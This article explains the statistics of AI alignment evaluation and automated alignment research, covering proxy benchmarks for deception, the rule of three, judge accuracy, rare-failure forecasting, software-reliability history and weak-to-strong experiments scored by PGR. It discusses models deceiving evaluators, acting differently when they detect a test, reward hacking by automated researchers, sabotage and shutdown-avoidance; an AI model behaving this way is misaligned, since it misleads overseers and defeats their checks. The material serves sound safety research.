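# How far large-scale testing and automated research can raise confidence in AI alignment

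## What it means to be confident that an alignment method works

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems behave as their developers intend. A large language model's behaviour comes from training on enormous amounts of text and feedback, not from hand-written rules, and the trained model can flatter its users, cheat on tasks it cannot do, or assert things that its other answers contradict. An alignment method is a training or oversight technique meant to prevent this. The best known is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training makes the preferred kind more likely. OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) described it as the company's main technique for aligning its released models. The same document explained that the technique may stop working because it relies on people judging answers accurately, and a model might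 learn to tell its evaluators what they want to hear.

Developers increasingly hand parts of alignment research to AI systems, which propose methods, run experiments and grade the results. They also test models on a scale no human team could manage. How much confidence this justifies depends on the exact claim.

Suppose a laboratory says that its new training method makes a model less deceptive. It cannot measure deceptiveness directly, so it uses a proxy, a measurable stand-in. Its proxy is a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions with a scoring rule. Each question has two versions. One asks for a fact in neutral terms, and the other gives the model a role with a reason to lie, such as selling a faulty product. The laboratory counts a lie whenever the second answer contradicts the first. On 200 questions, the original model lies 30 times (15%) and the retrained model lies 18 times (9%).

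### Sampling, measurement and transfer

A different 200 questions would have produced different counts. The standard error measures this sampling error. For the difference between two proportions p₁ and p₂, each from n questions, it is √(p₁(1−p₁)/n + p₂(1−p₂)/n), which here comes to 3.2 percentage points. The usual 95% range extends about two standard errors either side of the observed 6-point fall, from slightly below zero to a little over 12, so the method may have no effect. With a hundred times as many questions, 20,000 per model, and the same percentages, the standard error falls tenfold and the range narrows to between 5.4 and 6.6 points. This holds only if the questions are really different and not rewordings of the original 200. The laboratory should also repeat the training from several random starting points, since a single trained model may have done well by chance.

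The benchmark may also fail to measure deception. The retrained model might have learned to give vague answers that the scoring rule does not count as lies, or to tell the same falsehood in both versions of a question, so that no contradiction appears. Another 20,000 questions of the same design would have the same fault, and the narrower range of uncertainty would make the wrong conclusion look more secure.

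Even a good measurement may not hold outside the conditions in which it was made. The laboratory tested one model in staged conversations, while its customers will use a larger model for months of real work. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is or may be in a test, makes this worse, since a model could be honest in tests and less honest elsewhere. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, met this problem after finding that Claude 4 models took harmful actions in staged scenarios. Its researchers did not at first know which remedies would also work outside those scenarios. Training on a small set of conversations in which the model advises a user about an ethical dilemma brought the measured failure rate to zero. Giving advice is quite unlike acting in those scenarios, so the result is some evidence that the training transfers, but from one artificial setting to another.

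The three doubts add up:

observed improvement − improvement in real use = sampling error + measurement error + transfer error

Suppose measured lying on a benchmark falls by 6 points, but endless testing on the same benchmark would have shown a fall of 5. Limited testing then accounts for 1 point of error. Only 3 of the 5 points reflect less lying, and the other 2 come from vaguer answers, which the benchmark wrongly counts as improvement. The larger model in daily use improves by only 1 point, so applying the test result to it adds another 2 points of error. More tests of the same kind would remove the 1-point error from limited testing but leave the other 4 points.

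More computing power, or compute, therefore directly reduces only sampling error. Evaluators have become careful about how they use it. In *Optimal stopping* (2026), the AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests advanced models, introduced a tool that keeps an evaluation running where uncertainty is high and stops it where the estimates are precise or stable enough. The savings matter because some evaluations now use hundreds of millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process.

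Compute can also help with measurement and transfer, though less directly. The institute had earlier found that tests with a fixed budget can underestimate what AI agents can do, and a larger budget corrects that error. The laboratory could also run five more honesty benchmarks built on different principles, or retrain ten other models. If the improvement appeared in all of them, most people would reasonably believe the claim more. But somebody still has to judge whether the new benchmarks share the old one's fault and whether the ten models resemble the next model in the ways that matter, and standard errors don't include the uncertainty in those judgements.

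### Scale and automation

Scale means more tests, more models and more repetitions. Automation means that an AI system proposes, runs or judges the work. Either can occur without the other. A short program can put a million fixed questions to a model without an AI system doing any of the research, and an AI agent can design a single careful experiment. People tend to confuse the two because automation makes large-scale testing easy.

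Automation also introduces errors. If the laboratory uses an AI judge to identify lies, and the judge misclassifies honest errors as lies, it will do so across the whole test. OpenAI's 2022 document listed this among the limits of its approach, noting that AI assistance in evaluation can amplify even subtle biases in the assistant.

Letting an AI agent search for methods creates another risk. An automated alignment researcher is an agent that proposes alignment methods, runs the experiments and improves on the results, usually by hill-climbing, which means repeatedly changing a method and keeping the changes that raise a score. Suppose it tries a thousand useless methods on the 200-question benchmark. Each leaves the model's true rate of lying at 15%, or 30 questions on average. With the best-scoring method, the model will lie on only about 15 questions by luck alone, and the agent will appear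 to have halved deception. A held-out test, which is kept from whoever develops the method, easily exposes that kind of luck. It helps less against reward hacking, where a method raises the score without achieving what the score was meant to measure. If the winning method teaches the model to be vague, and the held-out questions also reward vagueness, the method will pass.

### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

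How far automation can go depends on how well anyone can check the work. Jan Leike distinguished crisp from fuzzy tasks in a November 2024 post on the blog *Musings on the Alignment Problem*, and *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) builds on that distinction. Crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, have clear criteria of success, and experts reliably agree on the right answer. Fuzzy tasks lack such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about them. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise. For example, anyone can tell whether a photograph contains a bus, though few could write down the rule. Fuzzy tasks are hard to supervise when human judgement is systematically flawed, and Bowkis and colleagues put many research tasks in that group. Nineteenth-century physicists, for instance, widely accepted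 a light-carrying aether despite having little evidence for it.

In the deception example, running the benchmark and computing the standard error are crisp tasks, while deciding whether the benchmark captures deception and whether the result will hold for the next model is fuzzy. The doubts that compute cannot directly reduce are therefore also the hardest to hand to a machine and then check. Even the crisp tasks involve some judgement. Bowkis and colleagues observe that an agent searching for bad behaviour has to choose which behaviours to look for, how to build the test environment and how to interpret what the model did.

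Research on making models more capable has less of this problem. A developer who wants a model to write better code can train it, measure the code and try again. For alignment, the corresponding signal would be whether a released model does something harmful, and developers can't safely collect it by releasing a model they don't trust. *Three types of automated alignment work* (Cotton-Barratt, 2026) separates empirical alignment research, which designs and runs experiments towards a given target, from conceptual research, which includes choosing the target and how to measure it. AI agents look well suited to the empirical work. Designing metrics is often the hardest part of a study, and it is harder to automate because there is no verifiable signal of progress.

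### From a proposal to working systems

In 2022, while at OpenAI, Leike proposed automating alignment research in *A minimal viable product for alignment*. He suggested that people could build a system just good enough, and just aligned enough, to help produce better alignment techniques, and then build on those techniques, rather than solve the whole alignment problem themselves. OpenAI adopted the approach that August, explicitly stating its belief that evaluating alignment research is substantially easier than producing it.

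In the online discussion of Leike's proposal, critics immediately disputed the belief that evaluating alignment research is easier than generating it. One argued that selecting ideas that look promising to a human reviewer also selects for ideas that fool the reviewer. Leike agreed that unaided people probably could not tell every good proposal from every bad one, but he was optimistic about people working with AI assistants that find flaws for them. Another participant replied that if evaluation were no easier than generation, it would also be hard to convince anyone of good proposals from human researchers. The response was that people are more likely to be convinced too easily, because informal arguments can look sound but contain hidden flaws. The participants did not settle whether evaluation is easier, and this remains the main question for anyone deciding how far to trust automated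 research.

In July 2023, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team under Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, to build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher". The company planned to then use vast amounts of compute to scale up that researcher's work. It gave itself four years to solve the core technical problems of aligning AI systems much smarter than people, and committed 20% of the compute it had secured so far. In a footnote, OpenAI specified that solving the problem included providing evidence and arguments that would convince the machine learning and safety community. In an interview that month, AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), Leike said he expected the field at large to automate the design and running of experiments, and saw his team's job as automating the higher-level decisions about what to research next.

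The team lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the group of about 25 people. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who said that it never received anything close to the promised share and that managers routinely refused its requests for extra capacity. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment. The team published experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but the plan as a whole never got the resources needed to test it, so its end is poor evidence about whether the idea works.

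After the team ended, Joe Carlsmith's essay *Can we safely automate alignment research* adopted Leike's milestone, arguing that making superintelligence safe may require a huge amount of difficult work in very little time, and that human researchers are slow and scarce. By 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, including Leike, had built agents that outperformed human researchers on one well-defined problem, which was to train a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision (*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*). Anthropic's summary of the study, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), cautioned that the problem was unusually well suited to automation and that the result did not make current models general-purpose alignment scientists.

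Later that year, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents devise training methods against ten alignment failures, including deception. They measured success on public benchmarks, and the best methods reduced the failures significantly. Anthropic's summary of the work, *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, acknowledges that such evaluations are "only proxies for real-world misalignment". In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", able to carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to build a full automated AI researcher by March 2028 and expects that such a system could also do alignment research. Its staff still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue.

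Wen and colleagues describe an agent that "turns compute into alignment progress". Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, want safety testing in which "spending more compute buys progressively more confidence". Progress does not always bring confidence, because a laboratory may improve a method without being able to show that it did. A good test may also reveal that earlier confidence was misplaced. Balcells Obeso and colleagues found that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a small model misaligned, which is a reason to trust such screens less until someone improves them. The goal should be calibrated confidence, meaning that claims held with 90% confidence turn out true about nine times in ten. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that automated research will produce calibrated confidence, because errors that reviewers cannot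 detect may survive into the final assessment.

### The kinds of check available

A laboratory can check a claim about deception in several ways that address different doubts. The cleanest is to use a problem with a known answer, which the experimenters hold back and use to score the AI researcher's work. This leaves little doubt about the measurement, but such problems are rare in alignment and may not resemble the ones that matter. Benchmarks are available for many more properties, but they are subject to the measurement doubt described above.

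Researchers can test detection methods by training a model to have a known fault, such as lying about a particular subject, and checking whether an auditor, an AI agent that probes a model for unwanted behaviour, finds it. Such a model is called a model organism. OpenAI's 2023 plan included this kind of test. Success shows that the auditor can find the kinds of faults people thought to plant, but faults that arise by accident in ordinary training may look different.

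Later observation tests transfer most directly. A laboratory predicts how often its model will deceive people, releases it and compares the prediction with what happens. This is acceptable only where a wrong prediction would do limited harm. Expert judgement, from people or AI reviewers, can address any of the three doubts, including those for which no score exists, but the objection that Leike's critics raised in 2022 applies to it. A mathematical proof needs no sampling because it covers every case that meets its assumptions. But proving that a model does not deceive requires a formal definition of deception, and the proof is useful only to the extent that this definition matches the behaviour people are worried about.

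## What large numbers of tests can show about rare failures

A benchmark of 200 questions can measure a fault that appears in 15% of answers. The failures that worry developers most, such as a model secretly sabotaging its task, are probably far rarer, and a test of ordinary size may not reveal any. If none appear, the developer must decide how much that result proves.

### The rule of three

Suppose a model fails each test with probability p, and the tests are independent, so that failing one makes failing another neither more nor less likely. The model passes one test with probability 1 − p and n tests in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

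(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is very nearly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost equal to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, if a model passes n tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, or about 1 in 1,000 after 3,000 tests. If the true rate were higher than that, 3,000 clean tests in a row would happen less than 5% of the time. The probability that the true rate is below the bound also depends on what the developer had reason to believe before testing, so it need not be 95%.

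Medicine adopted the rule early. Eypasch and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, credit it to a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley and recommend it to surgeons who report no complications. They looked at published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from a major blood vessel injury. The true rate of these outcomes could still have been as high as 0.4% or 12%, depending on the series.

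Kaur (2026) applies the same arithmetic to AI safety benchmarks in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts, and a model that refuses all of them could still comply with about 0.57% of such requests. If a model's true failure rate is 1 in 1,000, a test of 313 prompts will find no failures 73% of the time.

Language models need much lower failure rates because people use them so much. Establishing a bound of one in a million takes three million tests without a failure. A service that handles a billion queries a day and fails at exactly that rate would still fail 1,000 times a day. To bring the bound down to one failure a day, the developer would need three billion tests without a failure, or three days of traffic. A single failure among n tests raises the bound only from 3/n to about 4.7/n, although that failure may matter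 a great deal for other reasons.

When failures are rare, a clean test record is weak evidence that a new model fails less often than the old one. Kaur compares two possible failure rates, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000. A clean run on 520 prompts is only about 1.3 times as likely under the lower rate, so it hardly changes the odds. If the two rates are 1% and 0.5%, the same clean run is almost 14 times as likely under the lower one. Kaur concludes that existing benchmarks are large enough for common harms but far too small for rare ones.

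Skilled attackers can also provide evidence that a model is safe. Suppose a team would break an unsafe model 90% of the time and a safe one 10% of the time. By Kaur's calculation, one failed attack by that team provides about as much evidence as 4,400 clean prompts in the comparison at 1 in 1,000. These percentages are invented for illustration, and measuring the real rates would require models already known to be safe or unsafe.

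### What weakens the bound

The rule of three assumes independent tests. Developers usually reach large numbers by filling in templates, and a model that handles one version of a scenario safely will probably handle the next version safely too. Survey statisticians correct for this kind of overlap with the design effect. If each template produces m tests, and any two results from the same template have correlation ρ, the variance of the average result grows by the factor

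design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

because each result tends to move with the m − 1 others from its template. Dividing the number of tests by the design effect gives the number of independent tests that they are worth. For 10,000 tests from 100 templates, with ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.1 = 10.9, so the tests count as about 917. The bound from a clean record rises from 0.03% to about 0.33%.

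Producing more versions of the same templates hardly helps. As m grows, the effective number of tests approaches the number of templates divided by ρ, which is 1,000 here. Ten million tests from those 100 templates would still leave a bound of about 0.3%, while writing another 100 templates would halve it. When there are no failures, the correction is only approximate, and the developer can't estimate ρ from the results because they are all the same. The developer has to estimate ρ from some more common behaviour and hope that the value also applies to the rare failure.

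The judge that marks the answers also makes mistakes. If it catches a fraction s of real failures, the rate of failures it reports is s × p. A clean record bounds that product at 3/n, so the bound on the true rate is

p ≤ 3/(ns)

If the judge catches only a share s of all failures, the bound must be divided by s, so it doubles when the judge catches half and grows tenfold when it catches a tenth. To measure s, the developer needs a collection of known failures, and those tend to be the obvious ones. If the judge always misses some kind of failure, s is zero for that kind and no number of tests gives a bound. False alarms matter less when the tests turn up no real failures, because people can read the few transcripts that the judge flags. They matter more when the aim is to estimate a failure rate. If the true rate is 1 in 10,000, a judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000 will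 produce about ten false alarms for every real failure.

When an automated researcher tries many methods and keeps the one that scores best, that score is partly luck. If it tries 150 methods that are in fact equally good, the best score will, on average, be about 2.6 standard errors better than the method's true performance. With 10 methods the figure is 1.5, and with 1,000 it is 3.2. Larger tests reduce this bias because they reduce the standard error.

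Selection can also make clean test records misleading. A model with a 1% failure rate has about a 5% chance of passing 300 tests without a failure. If a developer has 150 such models, about seven will pass, and the rule of three will give each of them an upper bound of about 1%, which is equal to or slightly below its true failure rate. To keep the chance of any such mistake at 5% across all 150 candidates, the developer can divide the 5% by 150, which changes the bound from 3/n to about 8/n. Reaching the same bound then requires less than three times as many tests. This correction works only if someone has counted every candidate, including those the automated researcher abandoned.

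The effects of these three problems multiply. If 10,000 clean tests come from 100 templates, the judge catches half of all failures, and the model was picked from 150 candidates, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 1.7%. That is nearly 60 times the 0.03% calculated from the raw count alone.

### Tasks with many steps

AI agents carry out long tasks, so it is not obvious what should count as a single test. An evaluator checking whether an agent could complete a dangerous task, such as acquiring its own computing infrastructure, will rarely see a complete success. Evaluators therefore often divide the task into milestones and start the agent from a prepared position before each one. A clean record then means that the agent never got past a milestone.

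Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, examined what such a record implies about an agent that can keep trying. In their example, the agent has failed ten times at each of four milestones, which is compatible with a success chance of about 9% per milestone. If a failed attempt sends the agent back to the start, it must pass all four in a row, and the record supports, with 97.5% confidence, a chance of at most 1% that it finishes within 169 attempts. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, the same 1% limit holds for only 10 attempts.

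The risk grows much faster with the number of attempts when the agent can keep its progress after a failure. If a task has k milestones and each attempt at a milestone succeeds with a small probability p, the chance of completing the task in B total attempts is roughly Bpᵏ when every failure erases all progress, and (Bp)ᵏ/k! when no progress is lost. For four milestones, ten times as many attempts raises the risk tenfold if failures erase progress and ten-thousandfold if they don't. Before deciding how many tests to run, an evaluator therefore has to know whether the agent can save its work.

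Both results assume that the agent's chance of passing a milestone in real use never exceeds its chance in the test, whatever has happened before. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call this the transport assumption. The test does not check this assumption, and holding on average is not enough. Suppose one hidden circumstance, such as whether a certain password works, decides every attempt at two milestones. An agent that passes each milestone 1% of the time could then pass both 1% of the time, rather than the 0.01% found by multiplying the two chances.

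### Forecasting from near misses

Counting failures treats all safe answers alike, although some were much closer to failure than others. A language model chooses its words at random from a probability distribution, so the same query can produce a refusal 999 times and a harmful answer once. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses the probability of such harmful answers to predict failures that did not occur in the test.

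They first measure each query's elicitation probability, which is the chance that a sampled answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. For a fixed harmful answer, the model's own word probabilities give this number directly, without any sampling. They then convert each elicitation probability p into a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

The score rises with p, but it spreads out very small probabilities so that a straight line can describe them. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, gives reasons to expect such a line for many distributions. If S(ψ) is the fraction of queries that score above ψ, then for high scores

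log S(ψ) = aψ + b

where a is negative. Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. This is the Gumbel-tail method, after one of the standard distributions for extremes. To forecast the worst of n queries, they look for the score that one query in n exceeds. Setting S = 1/n gives

Q(n) = −(log n + b)/a

and the forecast elicitation probability is exp(−exp(−Q(n))).

In practice, the exponent of the worst query's elicitation probability shrinks by the same ratio with each tenfold increase in queries. Suppose the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶ and the worst in 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻⁴, so the exponent has shrunk by a third. The forecast is then about 10⁻²·⁷ for the worst query in 10,000 and about 10⁻¹·⁸ for the worst in 100,000. A test of 1,000 queries would probably have shown no failures, even though the forecast for 100,000 includes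 a query that fails about once in every 60 tries.

To test the method, the researchers had a model write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from small subsets of the queries and checked them against the larger sets. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were correct to within a factor of ten. Across all the sizes they tried, 72% of the forecasts of the single worst query were that close. But the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so some of the remaining forecasts were probably wrong by a factor of a thousand or more.

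An underestimate gives a developer false reassurance. The Gumbel-tail method underestimated the worst query 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of only the highest, did so 72% of the time. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes a scoring system for such estimates that accounts for both kinds of error, since underestimates can miss real failures and overestimates waste auditing effort.

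Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance that at least one answer in a deployment will be harmful. That chance can be high even when no single query is likely to produce harm, because many small probabilities add up. With 1,000 test queries and deployments of up to 500,000 queries, their forecasts were off by an average of 1.3 orders of magnitude, compared with 2.5 for forecasts based on the bell curve.

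Most of these experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful answer, although a model can give the same information in many wordings. In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries and checked them for a keyword. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst query would fail more than half the time. The researchers also tried multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown, with 100,000 different instructions describing the model's role. Forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice had an average error of 0.05. However, a model's answers to such questions may not match what it does when it can act freely.

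A line fitted to only ten points can shift with a different sample of test queries. The method also assumes that the worst queries in a large deployment are extreme versions of the worst ones in the test. If a model misbehaves only when a particular phrase appears, and no test query comes close to that phrase, the ten highest scores will not reflect the problem.

### Making failures common and correcting for it

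Elicitation probabilities take a lot of computation to measure when many different answers would count as harmful. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) showed that testing one answer per question can miss most of the questions a model will sometimes answer harmfully. They put 313 harmful questions to five openly available models. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most probable next word, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the questions. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each question, at least one was harmful for 74% of them. The corresponding figures rose from 1.6% to 64% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 0.3% to 18% for Olmo-3-7B.

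These figures depend heavily on the judge's accuracy. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, about 63% of questions that never drew a harmful answer would still appear to have one among 10,000 samples. The low figure for Olmo suggests that the judge made this mistake much less often, at least on Olmo's answers.

To avoid sampling 10,000 answers every time, Angell and colleagues use importance sampling, a standard technique for estimating rare events. They make an altered copy of the model that gives harmful answers more often, sample from the copy, and then correct for the alteration. Each harmful answer x receives a weight equal to its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy. For k sampled answers, the estimate is

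(1/k) × the sum, over the harmful answers, of P_original(x)/P_copy(x)

Suppose the copy gives 250 harmful answers out of 500, and each is 5,000 times less likely under the original model. Each harmful answer then has a weight of 1/5,000. The weights add up to 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives an estimated rate of 1 harmful answer in 10,000 for the original. At that rate, 500 answers sampled directly from the original would include no harmful ones about 95% of the time.

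In one set of experiments, importance sampling matched the results of direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. The comparison is weaker for rarer answers because the reference values came from 10,000 direct samples, which on average contain just one example of a 1-in-10,000 event. Some of the estimates go down to about 5 in a trillion, which is far too low for 10,000 direct samples to confirm.

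The estimate is correct on average if the copy can produce every harmful answer the original can, but it can still be far off when the number of samples is limited. For example, if the original model has two ways of causing harm and the copy almost always uses one of them, the sample may miss the other completely, in which case the estimate will be too low even though it looks precise.

Angell and colleagues also had another model reword 309 of the questions in 25 ways each without changing their meaning. The rewordings often changed the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For one question to the model Phi-4, the estimate rose from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000. A precise estimate for one wording is therefore weak evidence of how the model will respond when another user words the same request differently.

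To forecast the risk from new queries, the researchers estimated it for a random 30% of the reworded questions and used those estimates to predict the worst cases in the other 70%. The predictions were close. If they split the individual wordings at random, as their description suggests, versions of the same question would have appeared in both groups, and predicting the risk for new topics would be harder than in this test. Their method also requires access to the model's weights, the numbers set during training, so outside evaluators cannot use it on most commercial models.

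Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, need only to send prompts and read the replies. They approach a rare failure in stages, each of which is fairly common among the cases that reached the stage before. If F is the failure, and F₁ to Fₘ₋₁ are increasingly severe steps towards it, then

P(F) = P(F₁) × P(F₂ given F₁) × … × P(F given Fₘ₋₁)

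Their main example is a model that produces an enormously long reply, which wastes money and computing power. They begin with 1,000 random prompts and keep the 100 that led to the longest replies. They then make small random changes to those 100 to create new prompts, accepting a change only if the new reply is at least as long as the shortest of the 100 replies. Once they have 1,000 prompts again, they keep the top 100 and repeat.

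For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at a high reasoning setting, the length thresholds rose from 878 tokens to 1,719, then 8,118, and finally the target of 20,000. The first three stages each contributed a factor of 0.1 and the last about 0.335. Multiplying these factors gave an estimate of 3.35 in 10,000, from 3,700 evaluations. For GPT-5.4, the estimate was 1.3%, from 1,900 evaluations. Where the behaviour was common, 200 evaluations were enough.

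Eshra and colleagues compared their method with direct sampling in four cases and found good agreement. They make no claim about its accuracy for much rarer events. The approach also needs a scale of severity that leads up to the failure. Reply length is one such scale, but it is less clear how to measure partial progress toward sabotage. If a model behaved perfectly until it betrayed its user, the procedure would have no intermediate behavior to measure.

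### The inputs have to match

All of these calculations assume that the test inputs come from the same distribution as the inputs of interest. The rule of three bounds the failure rate only on the kind of query the developer tested. Jones and colleagues state this assumption for test and deployment queries, and point out that attackers may change their queries in response to the model.

An estimated failure rate can depend heavily on the distribution from which the test prompts are drawn. Eshra and colleagues used prompts made of word fragments, which a second, smaller model helped to generate at random. Replacing that smaller model changed the estimated failure rate by up to two orders of magnitude, even though the model under test stayed the same. Eshra and colleagues warn that their figures do not estimate how often the behaviour happens in real use.

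Suppose a fraction u of real queries belong to kinds that the tests leave out. If the model passes all n tests, its failure rate on the other queries is limited to about 3/n. But it might fail on every query of the missing kinds, so the overall rate could be as high as about 3/n + u. If u is 1%, this bound is just over 1% whether the model passes three million tests or three billion.

Developers can reduce u by testing on records of past conversations, as OpenAI does when it simulates deployment. But new users make requests that aren't in those records, and a model that detects it is being tested may respond differently even to an identical query.

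### What software engineers found

Engineers had the same problem decades ago with software for aircraft and nuclear plants. Critical systems in civil aircraft commonly had to have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) examined whether anyone could show that a program met such a target.

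They considered a program that has run for t₀ hours without failing, and an observer who started with no useful knowledge of its failure rate. Under their model of that ignorance, the probability that the program will run for another t hours without failing is

t₀/(t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, this is one half, so a thousand hours of perfect operation give only an even chance of another thousand. To have an even chance of a billion hours without failure, the observer would need to have already seen a billion, which is more than 100,000 years. An observer who starts with strong, well-founded beliefs about the program can accept a shorter test, but then most of the confidence comes from those beliefs.

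Finding and fixing faults does not solve the problem. Testing finds the frequent faults first, so each later fix takes longer and improves the program less. In Littlewood and Strigini's data from a military-style command and control system, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. A fix can also introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini saw no way to rule that out except to run the program again for a long time. This difficulty is worse for language models, because retraining a model to remove one failure can change its behaviour on unrelated queries.

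Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long testers would wait to see one failure in a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. The wait would average over a million years with one copy of the system, and 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once. They noted an exception for slow systems that engineers can test quickly. If a system receives one input a day in use, and each input takes a tenth of a second to test, the expected wait with one copy falls to 1.3 years.

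Short conversations with a language model fall closer to this exception, because a developer can run millions of them in parallel. Testing time becomes a problem again for agents that work on a task for a day. Three million such tests would take about 8,200 years of running time, or 300 days with 10,000 copies working around the clock, and the developer would have to start again after any substantial change to the model.

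In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) looked back at their paper from almost two decades earlier and denied that they had ever set a fixed limit on what testing could establish. The limit depends on the system and on the evidence people can collect about it. They wrote that faster and cheaper computers had made much larger tests possible, but that other doubts then became more important, such as whether the test oracle (the mechanism that decides if an output is correct) was completely trustworthy. For a language model, the oracle is often an AI judge. To support a bound of one in a million, the developer would have to know how often that judge misses a kind of failure that has not yet appeared.

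## Experiments in which AI researchers are scored against known answers

Weak-to-strong supervision, in which a less capable model trains a more capable one, is one of the few alignment problems with known answers. Wen and colleagues used it to test their automated alignment researchers in April 2026.

### Why a small model stands in for people

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) considers future models whose answers people cannot judge reliably enough to train them with feedback. If a model writes a million lines of complicated code, no reviewer can reliably judge whether the code is safe or does what the user wanted. The reviewer's feedback will contain mistakes, and the model may learn to reproduce them. Burns and colleagues, on OpenAI's superalignment team, had no such model to study, so they used a small model in place of the human supervisor and a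 larger one in place of the superhuman model.

They first train the small model, called the weak teacher, on correct answers to some task. It then labels new examples, some of them wrongly, and the larger model, called the strong student, trains on those labels. Finally, they train another copy of the larger model on the correct labels to find its ceiling, roughly the best it can do on the task.

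The student might copy the teacher, including its mistakes. But it might also do better than the teacher, because it has already learned a lot about the task from the text it trained on earlier. For example, a model that can write complicated code has probably learned enough to judge whether code follows the user's instructions. In that case the teacher only has to bring out this ability, and rough labels may be enough.

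The measure of success is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − weak teacher)/(ceiling − weak teacher)

Suppose the teacher is right on 60% of questions and the ceiling is 80%. A student that is right on 64.6% has recovered 4.6 of the 20 points between the teacher and the ceiling, so it scores 0.23. A student at 79.4% scores 0.97. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, points out that a student that imitates its teacher exactly, including its mistakes, scores 0. A student that does worse than its teacher has a negative score.

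A student with a high PGR can still get many questions wrong. In this example, the student with a PGR of 0.97 misses about a fifth of them, because the ceiling model does too. The score also becomes less stable as the teacher's accuracy gets closer to the ceiling. A one-point change in the student's accuracy changes the PGR by 0.05 when the teacher is 20 points below the ceiling, but by 0.25 when the gap is 4 points.

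Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family. On 22 sets of language questions, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when its teacher was at the level of GPT-2, a much older model. An extra training term that rewarded the student for confident predictions, even when they contradicted the teacher's labels, raised this to nearly 80%. Students usually recovered only about 10% on reward modelling, which means predicting which of two chatbot replies people will prefer. Reward modelling is also the task closest to how developers align models in practice.

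The experiment is probably easier than the problem it represents. The student was trained on enormous amounts of human writing, which includes human-level work on most of these tasks. Superhuman knowledge might be harder to bring out because the training text contains no direct examples of it. Burns and colleagues also expect future models to be good at predicting what people would say, so those models could easily imitate a human supervisor's mistakes. Little in the training of today's students would teach them the particular mistakes of a small model.

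### Nine agents and two researchers

Wen and colleagues used two small, openly available Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba, a teacher with half a billion parameters and a student with four billion. Each training run took less than two hours. They prepared three datasets of questions with two possible answers. For chat, the model predicts which of two replies people preferred. For mathematics and coding, it judges whether a proposed solution is correct.

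Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers on the chat data. One method trains the student on all the teacher's labels, and another on only the confident ones. A third gets labels from the student without the teacher, and the fourth trains the student to write critiques that help the teacher judge. The best result was a PGR of 0.23.

Then nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 took over as agents. Each agent had its own workspace, and all nine shared a forum for findings and a store for code. The researchers removed all the correct labels from the workspaces. To test an idea, an agent trained a student, sent its predictions to a remote server and received a PGR. It could repeat this without limit. The best PGR reached 0.97 within five days, after a total of 800 agent-hours. The run cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

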